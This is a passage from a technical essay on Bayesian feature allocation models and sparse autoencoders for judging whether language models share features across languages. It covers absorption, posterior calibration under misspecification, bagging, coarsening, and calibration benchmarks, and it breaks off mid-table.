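The IBP also treats features as independent of one another given their frequencies, and this creates a bias towards absorption. Return to the 1,000 tokens with 100 negated English and 100 negated French ones, and compare two allocations:

- **Correct:** a general negation feature on all 200 tokens, and a specific feature on the 100 French ones.
- **Absorbed:** one feature on the 100 English tokens, and another on the 100 French ones, whose vector includes negation.

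Both allocations have two features and fit the activations equally well, but the IBP prior favours the absorbed one by 176 nats. When a feature is active on fewer than half the tokens, each additional token it is active on makes the allocation less probable under the prior. The prior does not encode that French negation implies negation, so it penalises the general feature's presence on each of the 100 French tokens as a separate coincidence.

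The prior on the vectors disfavors absorption, because the absorbed French vector is longer. If the general and specific vectors are perpendicular and have the typical length under that prior, the extra length lowers the log prior by about 1,150 nats in 2,304 dimensions, which is enough to prevent absorption with 1,000 tokens. But this penalty is fixed, while the saving grows with the data and exceeds it at about 6,600 tokens in the same proportions. Giving each language its own feature frequencies, as the hierarchical beta process does, makes the bias worse. With 500 tokens per language and $\kappa = 1$, the saving rises to roughly 250 nats.

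A full posterior could therefore assign probability near one to English and French having no shared negation feature, even when the model has one shared direction for negation. The Markov version of the IBP accounts for dependence between neighbouring tokens, but avoiding absorption requires a prior in which specific features can imply general ones, such as a hierarchical prior.

### A penalty that links tokens

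Jin and colleagues propose a remedy within SAE training. Their penalty, C2R, looks at how a latent's strengths are distributed over a whole batch of tokens. If $Z_i$ is the list of latent $i$'s strengths over the batch, $j$ is the latent with the most similar decoder column, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine between the two columns (or zero if it is negative), the penalty for each latent is proportional to

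$$\rho_{ij}^2 \big( \lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j \rVert_2 \big).$$

Suppose a negation feature has strength 1 on each of 100 English and 100 French tokens. The standard SAE penalty sums the activations, so it is 200 whether one latent covers both languages or each language has its own copy. C2R instead sums each latent's L2 norm across tokens, which gives $\sqrt{200} = 14.1$ for one latent but $\sqrt{100} + \sqrt{100} = 20$ for two. Its cosine weight also applies the full penalty to the copies but little of it to latents with no close neighbour. C2R therefore discourages duplicates that never fire on the same token, while the standard SAE loss does not.

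For absorption, the sum of norms favours the correct solution only if the general feature has more total squared strength on the tokens where it occurs alone than the specific part has on its own tokens. This is usually safe to assume, since the median ratio in a trained SAE was about 82. Jin and colleagues' stricter condition, which ensures that the penalty pushes against absorption, held for 88 percent of the absorption pairs they checked, and the exceptions were mostly pairs with little absorption. A feature that a language model uses mainly in one language could still fail the stricter condition.

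The table shows averages over five seeds for SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. OrtSAE penalises similar decoder columns directly. The last column measures how well the reconstruction preserves the model's output, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Absorption rate | Average highest cosine with another latent | Output preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.962 |
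| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.962 |
| BatchTopK with C2R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.960 |

C2R cut absorption by about two thirds without harming reconstruction. On Llama 3 8B, absorption fell from 14.7 to 4.1 percent. C2R had little effect on splitting, partly because even ordinary SAEs show little splitting on the spelling task. Matryoshka SAEs had even less absorption than C2R, but they preserved the output slightly less well, and Chanin and colleagues found that hedging is worse in their narrow inner dictionaries.

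Jin and colleagues did not test whether C2R improves judgements about sharing between languages, and they acknowledge that it may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar. For example, two latents for English and French negation with a cosine of 0.64 would receive a penalty weight of 0.41. Training can reduce the penalty by merging the latents or by pushing their columns apart. Either change would alter the evidence an analyst needs to decide whether the model uses one direction or two.

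## Can the posterior be trusted when the model is wrong?

The posterior of a feature allocation model is calibrated if its prior and likelihood are both correct. Neither is correct for a language model's activations, and with some of these errors, more data makes the posterior more confident but not more accurate.

### Calibration under a correct model

Imagine an analyst who simulates many data sets. Each time, the analyst draws an allocation and feature vectors from the prior, generates activations $X$ from them, and computes the exact posterior. Let $S$ be a statement about the allocation, such as "tokens 12 and 40 have a feature in common", and let $q(X)$ be its posterior probability. Among the data sets for which $q(X) = p$, the fraction in which $S$ is true is

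$$P(S \mid q(X)=p) = E\big[P(S \mid X) \mid q(X)=p\big] = E\big[q(X) \mid q(X)=p\big] = p.$$

The first step averages over all the data sets with the same posterior probability, and the second uses the definition of $q$. The argument works for any prior and any number of tokens. Similarly, as Huggins and Miller (2023) point out in *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors*, a 95 percent credible set contains the truth at least 95 percent of the time, on average over the prior.

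That average matters because the analyst's expectation can be wrong. In the earlier example with 100 candidate features, the analyst expected 30 percent to serve French. If 60 percent actually do, 62 latents fire and 54 of them (87 percent) are shared, but the formula still gives a probability of 0.66. The guarantee also requires the exact posterior, so it doesn't cover results from a stuck sampler or a mean-field approximation.

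### What contraction establishes

Other theorems concern a single fixed truth. A posterior contracts if almost all of its probability ends up close to the true value as the data grow. Chen, Gao and Zhao (2015), in *Posterior Contraction Rates of the Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Processes*, proved the first results of this kind for the IBP. They used the linear-Gaussian model, $X = ZA + E$, where $X$ has a row for each of $n$ tokens and a column for each of $p$ activation entries, the rows of $A$ are the feature vectors, and $E$ is noise. After averaging over normally distributed vectors, every column of $X$ has the distribution

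$$N\big(0,\ \sigma_A^2\, ZZ^\top + \sigma_X^2 I\big).$$

The allocation appears only through $ZZ^\top$, which records how many features each pair of tokens has in common. The theorem is about this matrix. If the true allocation $Z_0$ has $K_0$ features, almost all the posterior probability goes to allocations with

$$\lVert ZZ^\top - Z_0Z_0^\top \rVert_F^2 \le M\,\frac{K_0^4\,n^3}{p},$$

where the left side adds up the squared errors of all the entries and $M$ is an unspecified constant. The theorem requires $nK_0^2/p$ to tend to zero. For only 1,000 tokens and 20 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, this ratio is 174. Adding tokens raises it, because each token brings a new row of unknowns while the number of entries stays the same.

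Chen and colleagues also studied the phylogenetic IBP with two known groups of tokens, which could be French and English. The bound improves if few features occur in both groups, and it gets no worse if the grouping is irrelevant. Including the language of each token in the prior therefore helps most when the two languages share few features.

Knowing $ZZ^\top$ exactly might still not tell us whether several contexts share a feature. For example, one token each from English, French and Chinese could have either of two allocations. In the first, all three tokens share one feature and each also has a private one. In the second, each pair shares a different feature and no feature belongs to all three. Both allocations give every token two features and every pair one feature in common, so $ZZ^\top$ is the same. The IBP formula gives prior odds of $8\alpha/3$ for the first allocation against the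 second, and activations of any length leave these odds unchanged. The probability that all three languages share a feature is therefore 21 percent for $\alpha = 0.1$, 73 percent for $\alpha = 1$ and 99.4 percent for $\alpha = 64$. More varied tokens can help. For example, a fourth token with only the common feature would rule out the second allocation.

Contraction does not guarantee coverage either. In an example from Huggins and Miller, an analyst estimates a mean assuming the data have variance 1, when the true variance is 25. The posterior is centred on the sample mean with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$, so it contracts to the true mean at the usual rate. But the sample mean varies with a standard deviation of $5/\sqrt{N}$, so the 95 percent interval contains the true mean only about 30 percent of the time, however large $N$ is. In their simulation of six data sets with 100 observations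 each, five intervals did not contain the true mean.

### How activations depart from the model

An IBP model treats tokens as independent given the feature frequencies and vectors. *Priors in Time* reports that projecting a token's activation onto the preceding 500 activations captures up to 80 percent of its variance, whereas 500 random vectors in 2,304 dimensions would capture 22 percent of evenly spread noise. The activations also occupied more dimensions later in a text, and their correlations changed with position. Tokens early and late in a document therefore follow different distributions, which violates exchangeability as well as independence.

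Much of the dependence comes from topic, intent and style, which usually persist from one token to the next. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with a loss that encourages a fifth of the latents to stay similar on adjacent tokens. Classifiers that used these SAEs were more accurate than those that used ordinary SAEs at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from.

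A model that assumes independence counts such evidence repeatedly. In the earlier Tetris example, a factor that reduced the weighted error by 0.1 per token gained 50 nats over 1,000 tokens. Suppose those tokens come from 20 passages of 50 tokens, and that all the tokens in a passage carry the same information. The passages then provide only 1 nat of evidence, or odds of 2.7 to 1, but the model gives odds of $5 \times 10^{21}$ to 1. This is an extreme case, because real tokens are not perfect copies of their neighbours.

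The noise assumption fails too. The model treats whatever the features don't explain as independent normal noise, and in Claude 3 Sonnet the SAEs left up to 35 percent of the variance unexplained. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that signals along a latent's direction persist after the token on which it fires, and fade more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones. Adding a contribution from latents active several tokens earlier improved the reconstruction, but latents from shuffled documents did not. Part of what the model treats as noise is therefore predictable from earlier text. Normal noise with equal variance in every entry is also hard to reconcile with the activation entry in Gemma-3-4B that was 2,000 times larger than the median.

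The simplest IBP models also treat each feature as on or off. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) notes that an active SAE latent can take a very wide range of strengths, so knowing when it fires isn't enough to explain what it does. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) raises the concern that these exact strengths may carry uninterpretable information, and forces every latent to be 0 or 1 to prevent this. Such latents fit the on-or-off assumption even if the language model's own features aren't binary.

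A shared feature can look unshared when its strength varies between contexts. Suppose a language model writes negation along one direction $w$, with strength 1 in English and strength 2 in French. A feature allocation model whose features are only on or off can fit this exactly with one feature for both languages and another, with the same vector, for French alone, or with a separate feature for each language. Either way, the fit includes a French-only feature that doesn't exist. Adding a matrix of strengths, as Griffiths and Ghahramani do, removes this error, but the analyst then has to specify how the strengths vary.

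The assumption of one fixed direction per feature is also doubtful. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a classifier on the activations of Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They replayed a conversation in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. On questions related to the conversation, factual answers then scored as less factual along the classifier's direction than non-factual ones. The order of answers to general questions stayed roughly the same. The reversal occurred even though the classifier's training data included prompts that told the model to give opposite answers, which should have helped the classifier distinguish truth from expected behaviour.

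This doesn't show that the direction moved, since the language model may have changed what it represents as true. But an allocation model would record the same feature in both parts of the conversation, even though the same statement falls on opposite sides of it. A fixed interpretation of a direction can therefore mislead, as Lampinen and colleagues argue.

Other concepts may not have a single direction. *Priors in Time* considers activations that lie on a smooth curved surface. If an SAE reconstructs them accurately but activates no more latents than the surface has dimensions, the SAE must use different sets of latents for some neighbouring activations. If English and French text fall on different parts of the surface, one concept will seem to have separate features in the two languages.

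### Does the number of features keep growing?

The consequences of misspecification are clearest for mixture models, which assign each observation to a single component. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved that if the assumed component shape is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any particular number of components tends to zero as the data grow. The theorem applies when:

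- the true distribution is not a finite mixture of the assumed components, but such mixtures can approximate it arbitrarily well, and the prior gives probability to the close approximations;
- the component family is regular, which includes normal distributions with unknown mean and covariance.

The proof shows that the posterior must eventually concentrate near the true distribution, but that mixtures with at most $k$ components can't get arbitrarily close to it. The posterior probability of each $k$ therefore goes to zero as the data grow. If the prior sets an upper limit on the number of components, the posterior typically concentrates on that limit. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) had already warned that posteriors on the number of components can be expected to diverge when the component family is wrong.

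We can't tell from the theorem how fast this happens. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues, 2022) uses simulations and gene expression data to examine how much it matters in practice. Dirichlet process mixtures, whose prior on groups is the Chinese restaurant process, overestimated the number of clusters to a limited degree even when the component shape was correct. Overestimation was considerable with the wrong shape, including in models with a proper prior on the number of components. The clusters were often still interpretable.

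No published theorem appears to establish the same result for IBP models, though part of the original proof carries over easily. Given their vectors, $K$ on-or-off features produce a mixture of at most $2^K$ normal distributions, so a fixed number of features can't match a true distribution that isn't a finite mixture. The other part may fail because a model with independent features can't approximate every distribution, however many features it has. For instance, it can't represent two mutually exclusive languages as two independent features.

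Both steps do work in at least one case, though. Suppose the activations contain a single feature in one direction, with a strength that varies uniformly between 0 and $L$, plus normal noise of known variance. Independent on-or-off features in the same direction, with lengths $L/2$, $L/4$, $L/8$ and so on, each present on half the tokens, represent the strength in binary. Adding more of them brings the distribution closer to the true one, but no finite number matches it exactly. If the prior allows any finite number of features and any lengths and frequencies, then for every $K$ the posterior probability of $K$ or fewer features tends to zero as the number of tokens grows, even though the language model has only one feature. The number of inferred features could grow very slowly, since features much smaller than the noise barely improve the fit.

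Under the plain IBP prior, the expected number of features after $N$ tokens is about $\alpha \ln N$, so a rising count alone is not a sign of misspecification.

Experiments on factor models support the same conclusion as the theorem for mixtures, but less clearly. When factors differed slightly between studies, Tetris estimated 5 to 12 additional factors in each study. Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, fitted a normal factor model to an aerial image in which every pixel mixes light from several materials. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard formula that weighs fit against the number of components, selected seven materials when the reference labels had five. The sixth and seventh are probably artefacts, since the sixth was only another shade of grass. On simulated cancer mutations, BIC selected the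 largest number of components allowed even when the model was correct, so misspecification can't fully explain that result.

The extra features matter more than the total number of features to an analyst comparing languages. If the model fits French worse than English, the features that make up for the misfit will occur mainly in French, and the posterior can assign almost no probability to English sharing them.

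### Two wrong models that fit equally well

Suppose an analyst tests whether French shares an English negation feature by measuring how often the English latent fires on negated French tokens. Under the model, the latent fires on 60 percent of these tokens if the feature is shared and 40 percent if it isn't. The true rate is 50 percent, so both hypotheses are wrong by the same amount. The prior odds are even, so the log odds of sharing start at zero. Each token on which the latent fires adds $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$ nats, and each other token subtracts the same amount.

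The latent might fire on 5,050 tokens in one sample of 10,000 and on 4,950 in another. Each count is one standard deviation from an even split, so neither is unusual, and the samples should be read as agreeing. But the log odds of sharing are 40.5 nats in the first sample and −40.5 in the second, so the probability of sharing is $1 - 2.5 \times 10^{-18}$ in the first and $2.5 \times 10^{-18}$ in the second.

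More data make the problem worse. The average log odds stay at zero, but their standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of tokens.

| Tokens | Standard deviation of the log odds (nats) | Samples with a posterior above 0.95 or below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 12.8 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 40.5 | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | 405 | 99.4% |

Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, prove in general that if two wrong models fit equally well, the posterior probability of the first tends to 0 on half of all data sets and to 1 on the other half. Even when one model is better, with an expected advantage of one standard deviation of the total log ratio, the posterior gives it a probability near 0 on 16 percent of data sets.

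Near-ties between dictionaries are plausible. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that a dictionary can reconstruct activations almost perfectly without containing any of the true features, even if the activations are exact sums of those features. In their example with four known directions, none of the encoder directions matched a true one, but a correspondingly rotated decoder undid the error. Their analysis assumes that features very rarely coincide. It also leaves out the penalty on the latents' strengths, which could break some of the ties, though not necessarily in favour of the correct dictionary, as absorption shows.

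### Averaging over resampled data

A bagged posterior reduces this instability. The analyst draws $M$ observations with replacement from the original $N$, computes the posterior, repeats this about 100 times, and averages the results. With $M = N$, the bagged probability is 0.84 for the first sample of 10,000 tokens and 0.16 for the second. With $M = N^{0.75} = 1{,}000$, the values are 0.62 and 0.38. The two samples no longer completely contradict each other, because a data set resampled from either one can easily fall on the other side of an even split.

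Huggins and Miller prove that when two wrong models are equally good, the bagged probability is spread evenly between 0 and 1 if $M = N$. It tends to 0.5 if $M$ grows more slowly than $N$ but faster than $\sqrt{N}$. They recommend $M = N^{0.95}$ by default and $M = N^{0.75}$ when the model is badly wrong and data are plentiful.

They tested the method on family trees of 13 whale species, using five models of how DNA and proteins evolve. With ordinary posteriors, the simplest model's 99 percent credible set of trees overlapped by at most 0.2 percent with any other model's. With bagging, every pair of models overlapped, typically by 30 to 50 percent. Bagged results from the two halves of the data also typically overlapped by 21 to 56 percent, whereas ordinary posteriors often overlapped little or not at all. Overlap alone is weak evidence, because a very vague posterior overlaps with everything,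 but most of the bagged posteriors also gave substantial probability to the two trees that the most flexible DNA model favoured.

For yes-or-no questions, bagging makes the answers more stable and less extreme but doesn't reliably calibrate them. Suppose half of all features are shared, and the latent fires on 50 percent of French tokens whether or not the feature is shared. The observations then carry no information about sharing, so the calibrated answer is 0.5. Bagging with $M = N$ gives some features a probability above 0.9, though only half of those are shared. A much smaller $M$ gives about 0.5, but it also discards evidence when the model is correct and the data are informative.

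Bagging does better for quantities such as a feature's frequency. In the example with the wrong variance, bagging with $M = N$ adds the variance of the sample mean to that of the posterior, which gives $25/N + 1/N$. The 95 percent interval then contains the truth about 95 percent of the time instead of 30. If the assumed variance had been correct, $M = N$ would have made the interval too wide, with 99.4 percent coverage. Huggins and Miller show that $M = 2N$ corrects this. The best $M$ is therefore larger for estimating a frequency than for deciding whether a feature is shared.

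Obstacles remain for language models. The theory for choosing between models covers only independent observations. Resampling whole documents instead of tokens would be a natural remedy, but the theory for that is still undeveloped. The runs would also take a long time. At BeFOND's training speed, 100 runs would take about 58 days on one eight-processor machine, although an analyst with more machines could run them in parallel. The analyst would also have to recognise the same feature in every run, which is as difficult as matching latents across seeds.

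### Weakening the likelihood

Tempering raises the likelihood to a power below 1, so that each observation counts for less. BeFOND's rolling prior has the opposite effect. The best-developed version of tempering is the coarsened posterior, which Miller and Dunson introduced in 2019. Instead of assuming that the model produced the observed data exactly, it assumes that the model produced data close to them. Li and Huggins (2024), in *Structurally Aware Robust Model Selection for Mixtures*, give its practical form as

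$$p_\alpha(\theta \mid x) \propto p(\theta)\,\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid \theta)\Big]^{\alpha/(N+\alpha)}.$$

Here $p(\theta)$ is the prior, $p(x_i \mid \theta)$ is the likelihood of one observation, and $\alpha$ is unrelated to the IBP parameter. The data never count for more than $\alpha$ observations, however large $N$ becomes. $1/\alpha$ should roughly match the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model. In the negation example, this divergence is 0.0204 nats for both hypotheses, which suggests $\alpha = 49$. The table compares the methods on the same two samples.

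| Method | Probability of sharing, 5,050 tokens fire | Probability of sharing, 4,950 tokens fire |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | $1 - 2.5 \times 10^{-18}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-18}$ |
| Bagged, $M = N$ | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Bagged, $M = N^{0.75}$ | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Coarsened, $\alpha = 49$ | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Coarsened, $\alpha = 1{,}000$ | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The result depends heavily on $\alpha$, and outside a constructed example nobody knows the divergence. Analysts usually compare dozens of values of $\alpha$, and each needs its own slow sampling run. Limiting the evidence can also leave the posterior too uncertain. If the latent fired on 55 percent of tokens, the data would clearly favour sharing, but with $\alpha = 49$ the probability of sharing could never exceed about 0.88.

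Tempering can restore calibration if the model's only error is treating repeated evidence as independent. In the example with 20 passages of 50 identical tokens, raising the likelihood to the power 1/50 reduces the 50 nats to the correct 1 nat. But no single power suits every feature, because a topic may persist for a whole document while a spelling feature can change from one token to the next.

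Li and Huggins found a similar weakness when they fitted normal components to simulated data from two equally large, skewed clusters. The coarsened posterior recovered both clusters when they were equally skewed, but when one was more skewed, it split that cluster. A feature allocation model that fits English better than French could likewise produce spurious features for French.

### Allowing for misfit in each component

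Li and colleagues avoid this weakness by judging each component separately. Their accumulated cutoff discrepancy criterion starts with an ordinary fit for every candidate number of components $K$. It then estimates how far the noise in each component departs from the assumed noise distribution, which gives a discrepancy $\hat D_k$, and adds up only the amounts above a tolerance $\rho$:

$$R^\rho(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\ \hat D_k - \rho\big).$$

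The method chooses the smallest $K$ that minimises this sum. A component whose misfit is below $\rho$ adds nothing to the sum, so splitting it to improve the fit does not reduce it.

In the aerial image, the criterion gave the correct number of materials, five, while parallel analysis, a common method that compares the data with randomly shuffled copies, gave three. On six test sets of blood cell measurements, the criterion grouped cells as accurately on average as the coarsened posterior and took 2 hours instead of 30. A simpler method, which looks for the point where extra clusters stop helping much, did slightly better than both. On 80 sets of gene expression data, the criterion's estimate of the number of cell types was off by 2.4 on average, the smallest error of the six methods compared. It was exactly right only 15 percent of the time.

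Li and colleagues prove that their method finds the right number of components in large samples, both for mixtures and for matrix factorisation, the family that includes factor models. The proof assumes that the analyst knows $\rho$ and that every model with too few components fits clearly worse. When the discrepancy is KL divergence, the required gap for matrix factorisation is $\sqrt{K\rho/2}$, measured in a distance that never exceeds 2. With a dictionary of 16,384 features, a gap that large is possible only if $\rho$ is below about 0.0005. The tolerance for the blood cell data was 1.16, so the theorem is unlikely to help with a dictionary of that size.

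The criterion also returns a single number of components without probabilities, so an analyst could not tell from it whether a particular feature has a 60 or a 95 percent chance of being shared. The result depends on the tolerance $\rho$ as much as the Bayes factor for two directions depended on the assumed noise. A large $\rho$ can merge English and French negation into one feature, and a small $\rho$ can separate them. Li and colleagues prefer to choose $\rho$ using similar data with known answers, as they did with six other sets of blood cells that experts had sorted by hand. For a language model, this would require features that researchers already know to be shared or separate.

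## How could calibration be tested when nobody knows the true features?

Nobody knows for certain which features a language model shares between languages, so an analyst can't compare a method's probabilities with the right answers. The answers are known for simulated data, but those data may not resemble real activations. With real activations, the analyst can still check some consequences of sharing, such as whether a latent fires in a new language or whether changing it alters the output there.

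### Checking the algorithm on its own assumptions

Simulation-based calibration is the least realistic test, but an analyst should run it first because it catches programming errors and stuck samplers. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a procedure that would work as follows for a feature allocation model:

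1. Draw an allocation and its feature vectors from the prior.
2. Generate activations from them.
3. Run the inference algorithm on the activations to get $L$ posterior draws.
4. Pick a numerical quantity, such as the number of features that tokens 12 and 40 have in common, and count how many of the draws give a lower value than the true allocation.

If the algorithm is correct, the true allocation and the draws all come from the same posterior, so this count (the rank) is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $L$. Over many repetitions, the histogram of ranks should be flat. A U shape means the posteriors are too narrow on average, a hump means they are too wide, and a slope means they are biased. The ranked quantity must not depend on column labels, because "feature 7" may be a different feature in each draw.

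The original procedure has two weaknesses here. Allocations are discrete, so the true value often ties with the draws, which makes the ranks non-uniform even for a perfect algorithm. The procedure can also pass a program that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) fixes the first problem by breaking ties at random and the second by ranking quantities that depend on the data, especially the likelihood.

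The earlier example with 100 candidate features shows why the likelihood helps. There, 30 percent of candidates are shared, and a latent fires on French with probability 0.9 if its feature is shared and 0.2 if it isn't. Suppose a faulty program answers "shared" 30 percent of the time regardless of the data. If we compare the answers themselves (1 for shared, 0 for unshared), the truth ranks above a single draw from the program half the time, as it would for a correct program. If we compare the probability of the observed firing given each answer, the truth ranks above the draw 65 percent of the time, which reveals the fault.

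For yes-or-no questions, it may be simpler to use a reliability diagram, which plots stated probabilities against observed frequencies. *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026) recommends this for discrete unknowns. If the diagram were the only test, a program that ignores the data and reports the prior would also pass, because the prior is calibrated.

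Talts and colleagues found that about 20 simulations per histogram bar work well, so a histogram with 20 bars needs 400 fits. Two hours was roughly the limit for Doshi-Velez's accelerated sampler on its largest test sets. If each fit takes that long, one machine would need about 33 days. The fits are independent, so several machines could divide the work.

An algorithm could work on data sets drawn from an IBP prior and still fail on activations, which may look nothing like them. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, therefore start from the posterior given the real data. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes the steps. The analyst draws an allocation from that posterior, simulates new data from it, fits the model to the real and simulated data together, and ranks the original draw among draws from the new posterior. This tests the algorithm on allocations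 that are plausible given the real data, but each refit uses more data than the original fit. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) uses calibration simulations to correct the intervals, which could help when a mean-field approximation gives intervals that are consistently too narrow.

All of these methods still simulate data from the analyst's own model. In the earlier example of 20 passages with 50 identical tokens each, a flawless sampler would pass every check but greatly understate the uncertainty, because the simulated tokens would be independent and so lack the repetition that causes the error.

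### Synthetic activations with known features

A harder test uses data that break the model's assumptions but whose true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a generator of such data for testing SAEs. Its standard version places 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active per sample. Target frequencies range from 0.05 percent to 40 percent. About two thirds of the features (10,880) belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of a parent can be active at a time. Features are also weakly correlated, and their strengths vary from sample to sample.

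All of this violates the assumptions of an IBP model with independent on-or-off features, so SynthSAEBench would test how well calibrated the model's probabilities remain when its assumptions are wrong. So far researchers have used it to test whether SAEs find the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, reasoning that real SAEs also have fewer latents than the language model has features. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88 when each latent was used to detect its closest feature. Classifiers trained on the true feature labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contain information that the SAEs fail to extract. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one after another, reconstructed the activations best but had poor latents.

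Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a larger gap between reconstruction and recovery in a simpler simulation. They placed 3,200 features at random in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, while BatchTopK found a close match for only 3 of the 3,200.

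Feature directions overlap more in this simulation than in SynthSAEBench, which makes the features harder to recover. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the absolute cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour is typically about 0.35, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. The exact recovery rates therefore may not carry over to language models.

Which features the SAEs missed matters more for measuring sharing. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. In a language model, features used in many languages are probably more common overall than features used in only one. If so, an analysis of only the recovered features would overstate how much the languages share, even if every individual probability were correct.

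Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that nobody knows how to set the number of features, the correlations or the hierarchy to match a real model, and that real models may have properties nobody has thought to simulate. A test of sharing also has to add contexts and documents, which the standard version lacks, and pairs of similar directions. The standard version's directions are nearly perpendicular, so it almost certainly contains no pair like the English and French negation directions, which have a cosine of 0.64.

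### Can benchmark scores replace known features?

Researchers usually judge SAEs on real activations by indirect measures, such as how easily people or language models can interpret the latents. A high score on these measures does not establish that the latents match the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues tested the measures by training SAEs in which part of the network stays random. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, these baselines scored about as well as fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing on RAVEL.

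One of the baselines is only partly random, because it lets each decoder column move as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stays at or above 0.8. A column can then be 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times a true feature's direction, which gives it a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature, enough to learn a good deal. Still, the results show that good scores do not establish that latents match features. A frozen dictionary would also be a useful control for a sharing analysis. If random directions produce equally confident probabilities of sharing, the confidence does not come from the model's features.

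Some of the benchmarks are unreliable in themselves. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from SAEBench, the most widely used suite. He repeated each on the same SAE with different seeds, followed the scores during training, and compared three of them with known quality on SynthSAEBench. The results varied widely:

- Sparse probing with 113 data sets was the most reliable measure, with scores that varied by only about 0.2 percent between repeats.
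- Targeted probe perturbation, which removes latents and checks whether only the intended classifier suffers, had no correlation with the quality of the dictionary at its usual setting. At some settings it fell as training went on.
- Spurious correlation removal, which tests whether removing latents can correct a biased classifier, ranked a perfect set of latents below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

Chanin's comparison with a perfect answer is a good test for any measure of calibration too. The Brier score passes it by construction. If $p_i$ is the stated probability of statement $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not, the score is

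$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who knows the outcome for certain can score 0, and one who is uncertain gets the lowest expected score by stating the true probability.

### A protocol with planted sharing

SynthSAEBench lets users change any part of its generator, so an analyst could use it to directly test probabilities of sharing. The design and results in this example are invented for illustration.

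1. Generate activations for five contexts, each with its own feature frequencies.
2. Plant 100 concepts. Of these, 20 use one direction in all five contexts, 50 use one direction in three contexts and another in the other two, and 30 use a different direction in every context. Different directions for the same concept have cosines between 0.5 and 0.8, which is close to the range for negation.
3. Mark the tokens on which each concept is active, much as Nguyen and colleagues' sentence pairs mark negation, and fit the allocation model without telling it which contexts share a direction.
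4. For each concept and each pair of contexts, record the fraction of posterior samples in which one feature covers the concept's tokens in both contexts and no context-specific feature covers them as well.

Without the last condition, a model could split two similar directions into a common part and two specific parts, and the common part would look like a shared direction.

Five contexts form ten pairs, so there are 1,000 statements about sharing. The 20 fully shared concepts make 200 of them true. The 50 partly shared concepts make another 200 true, four each, because a group of three contexts forms three pairs and a group of two forms one. The correct base rate is therefore 40 percent.

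The analyst also tries two simpler methods. One counts the concept as shared if the estimated directions have a cosine of at least 0.7. The other trains 20 SAEs from different seeds and uses the fraction in which a single latent represents the concept in both contexts as the probability that it is shared. The table groups the statements by the probability each method gives them.

| Stated probability | Posterior: statements | Average | In fact shared | Seeds: statements | Average | In fact shared |
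|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 500 | 0.02 | 12% | 300 | 0.04 | 15% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 60 | 0.30 | 40% | 260 | 0.30 | 30% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 80 | 0.70 | 55% | 240 | 0.70 | 55% |
| 0.9 or above | 360 | 0.98 | 76% | 200 | 0.96 | 72% |

The posterior is overconfident at both ends. Of the 360 statements it assigns an average probability of 98 percent, only 272 (76 percent) are true. The seed frequencies are about right in the second row but are also poorly calibrated at the top. The cosine rule is correct for 300 of its 420 "yes" results and 480 of its 580 "no" results.

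The Brier score splits into a part due to miscalibration and a remainder, which is the score a method would get if the analyst replaced each stated probability with the true frequency in its group. These figures treat all probabilities within a group as equal to the group's average.

| Method | Brier score | Due to miscalibration | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.40 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.240 |
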